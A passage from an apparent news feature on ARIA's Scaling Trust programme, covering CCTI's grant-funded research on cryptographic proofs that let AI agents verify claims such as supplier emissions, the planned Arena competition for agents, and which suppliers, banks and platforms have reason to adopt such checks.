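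The proofs about the steel are still at the research stage. CCTI has a £2.4 million grant from ARIA and is a collaboration between the University of Cambridge, the non-profit SINE Foundation, the research group Ink & Switch and the startup Light Squares. It plans to use game theory to work out which evidence is worth producing. It will also build prototypes with language models to measure how much cryptography helps agents reach agreements when they don't trust each other.

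CCTI's grant comes from ARIA's £49.8 million Scaling Trust programme, which funds basic research, open-source tools and a competition called the Arena. The call for proposals offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million. ARIA wants tools that can turn a user's wishes into a security policy, negotiate a shared policy with another agent, find a protocol that enforces it, and give the user a verifiable report. The programme thesis suggests using secure hardware now for lower-stakes deals, and cryptography for higher-stakes deals where the calculations are simple or the parties can tolerate the overhead.

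According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust* page, the Arena will be a physical space in the UK where agents run organizations in a small economy, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will try to run successful organizations, and others will earn rewards for finding weaknesses. ARIA expects to open the Arena in early 2027, with an initial prize pool of £8 million.

The Arena could test agents against opponents that look for gaps in the checks. According to the call, ARIA will score agents on how well they complete their tasks and follow their security policies. An agent whose deal harmed outsiders might therefore lose no points unless its security policy forbade such deals.

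### Who would want the checks

An honest supplier without a reputation has the most to gain, because proofs could win it customers who would otherwise stay with companies they know. An established supplier has less reason to support a system that helps new competitors. A supplier with high emissions would prefer to keep its records private, but if enough others prove that their emissions are low, customers may start to assume that a supplier without a proof has high emissions.

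A large manufacturer could require proofs and leave its suppliers to pay for them. A small one might find few suppliers willing to provide them. Regulation can also create demand for proofs. Kleppmann's group has looked at using similar proofs for EU rules that require companies to verify that certain products don't come from recently deforested land.

Banks and card companies have a reason to adopt payment mandates if they bear the cost of fraud, but they may wait until losses are high. Shikiar recalls that the US payment industry moved from magnetic stripes to more secure chips only after fraud had cost it billions of dollars.

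According to the programme thesis, without new infrastructure, agents will usually deal with each other through shared platforms that control identity, rules and fees. A platform that makes money as a trusted go-between has little reason to help agents verify each other directly.

Some buyers may also prefer not to know the truth. A manufacturer that wants to advertise low-carbon products can repeat its supplier's unverified claim and blame the supplier if the claim turns out to be false.
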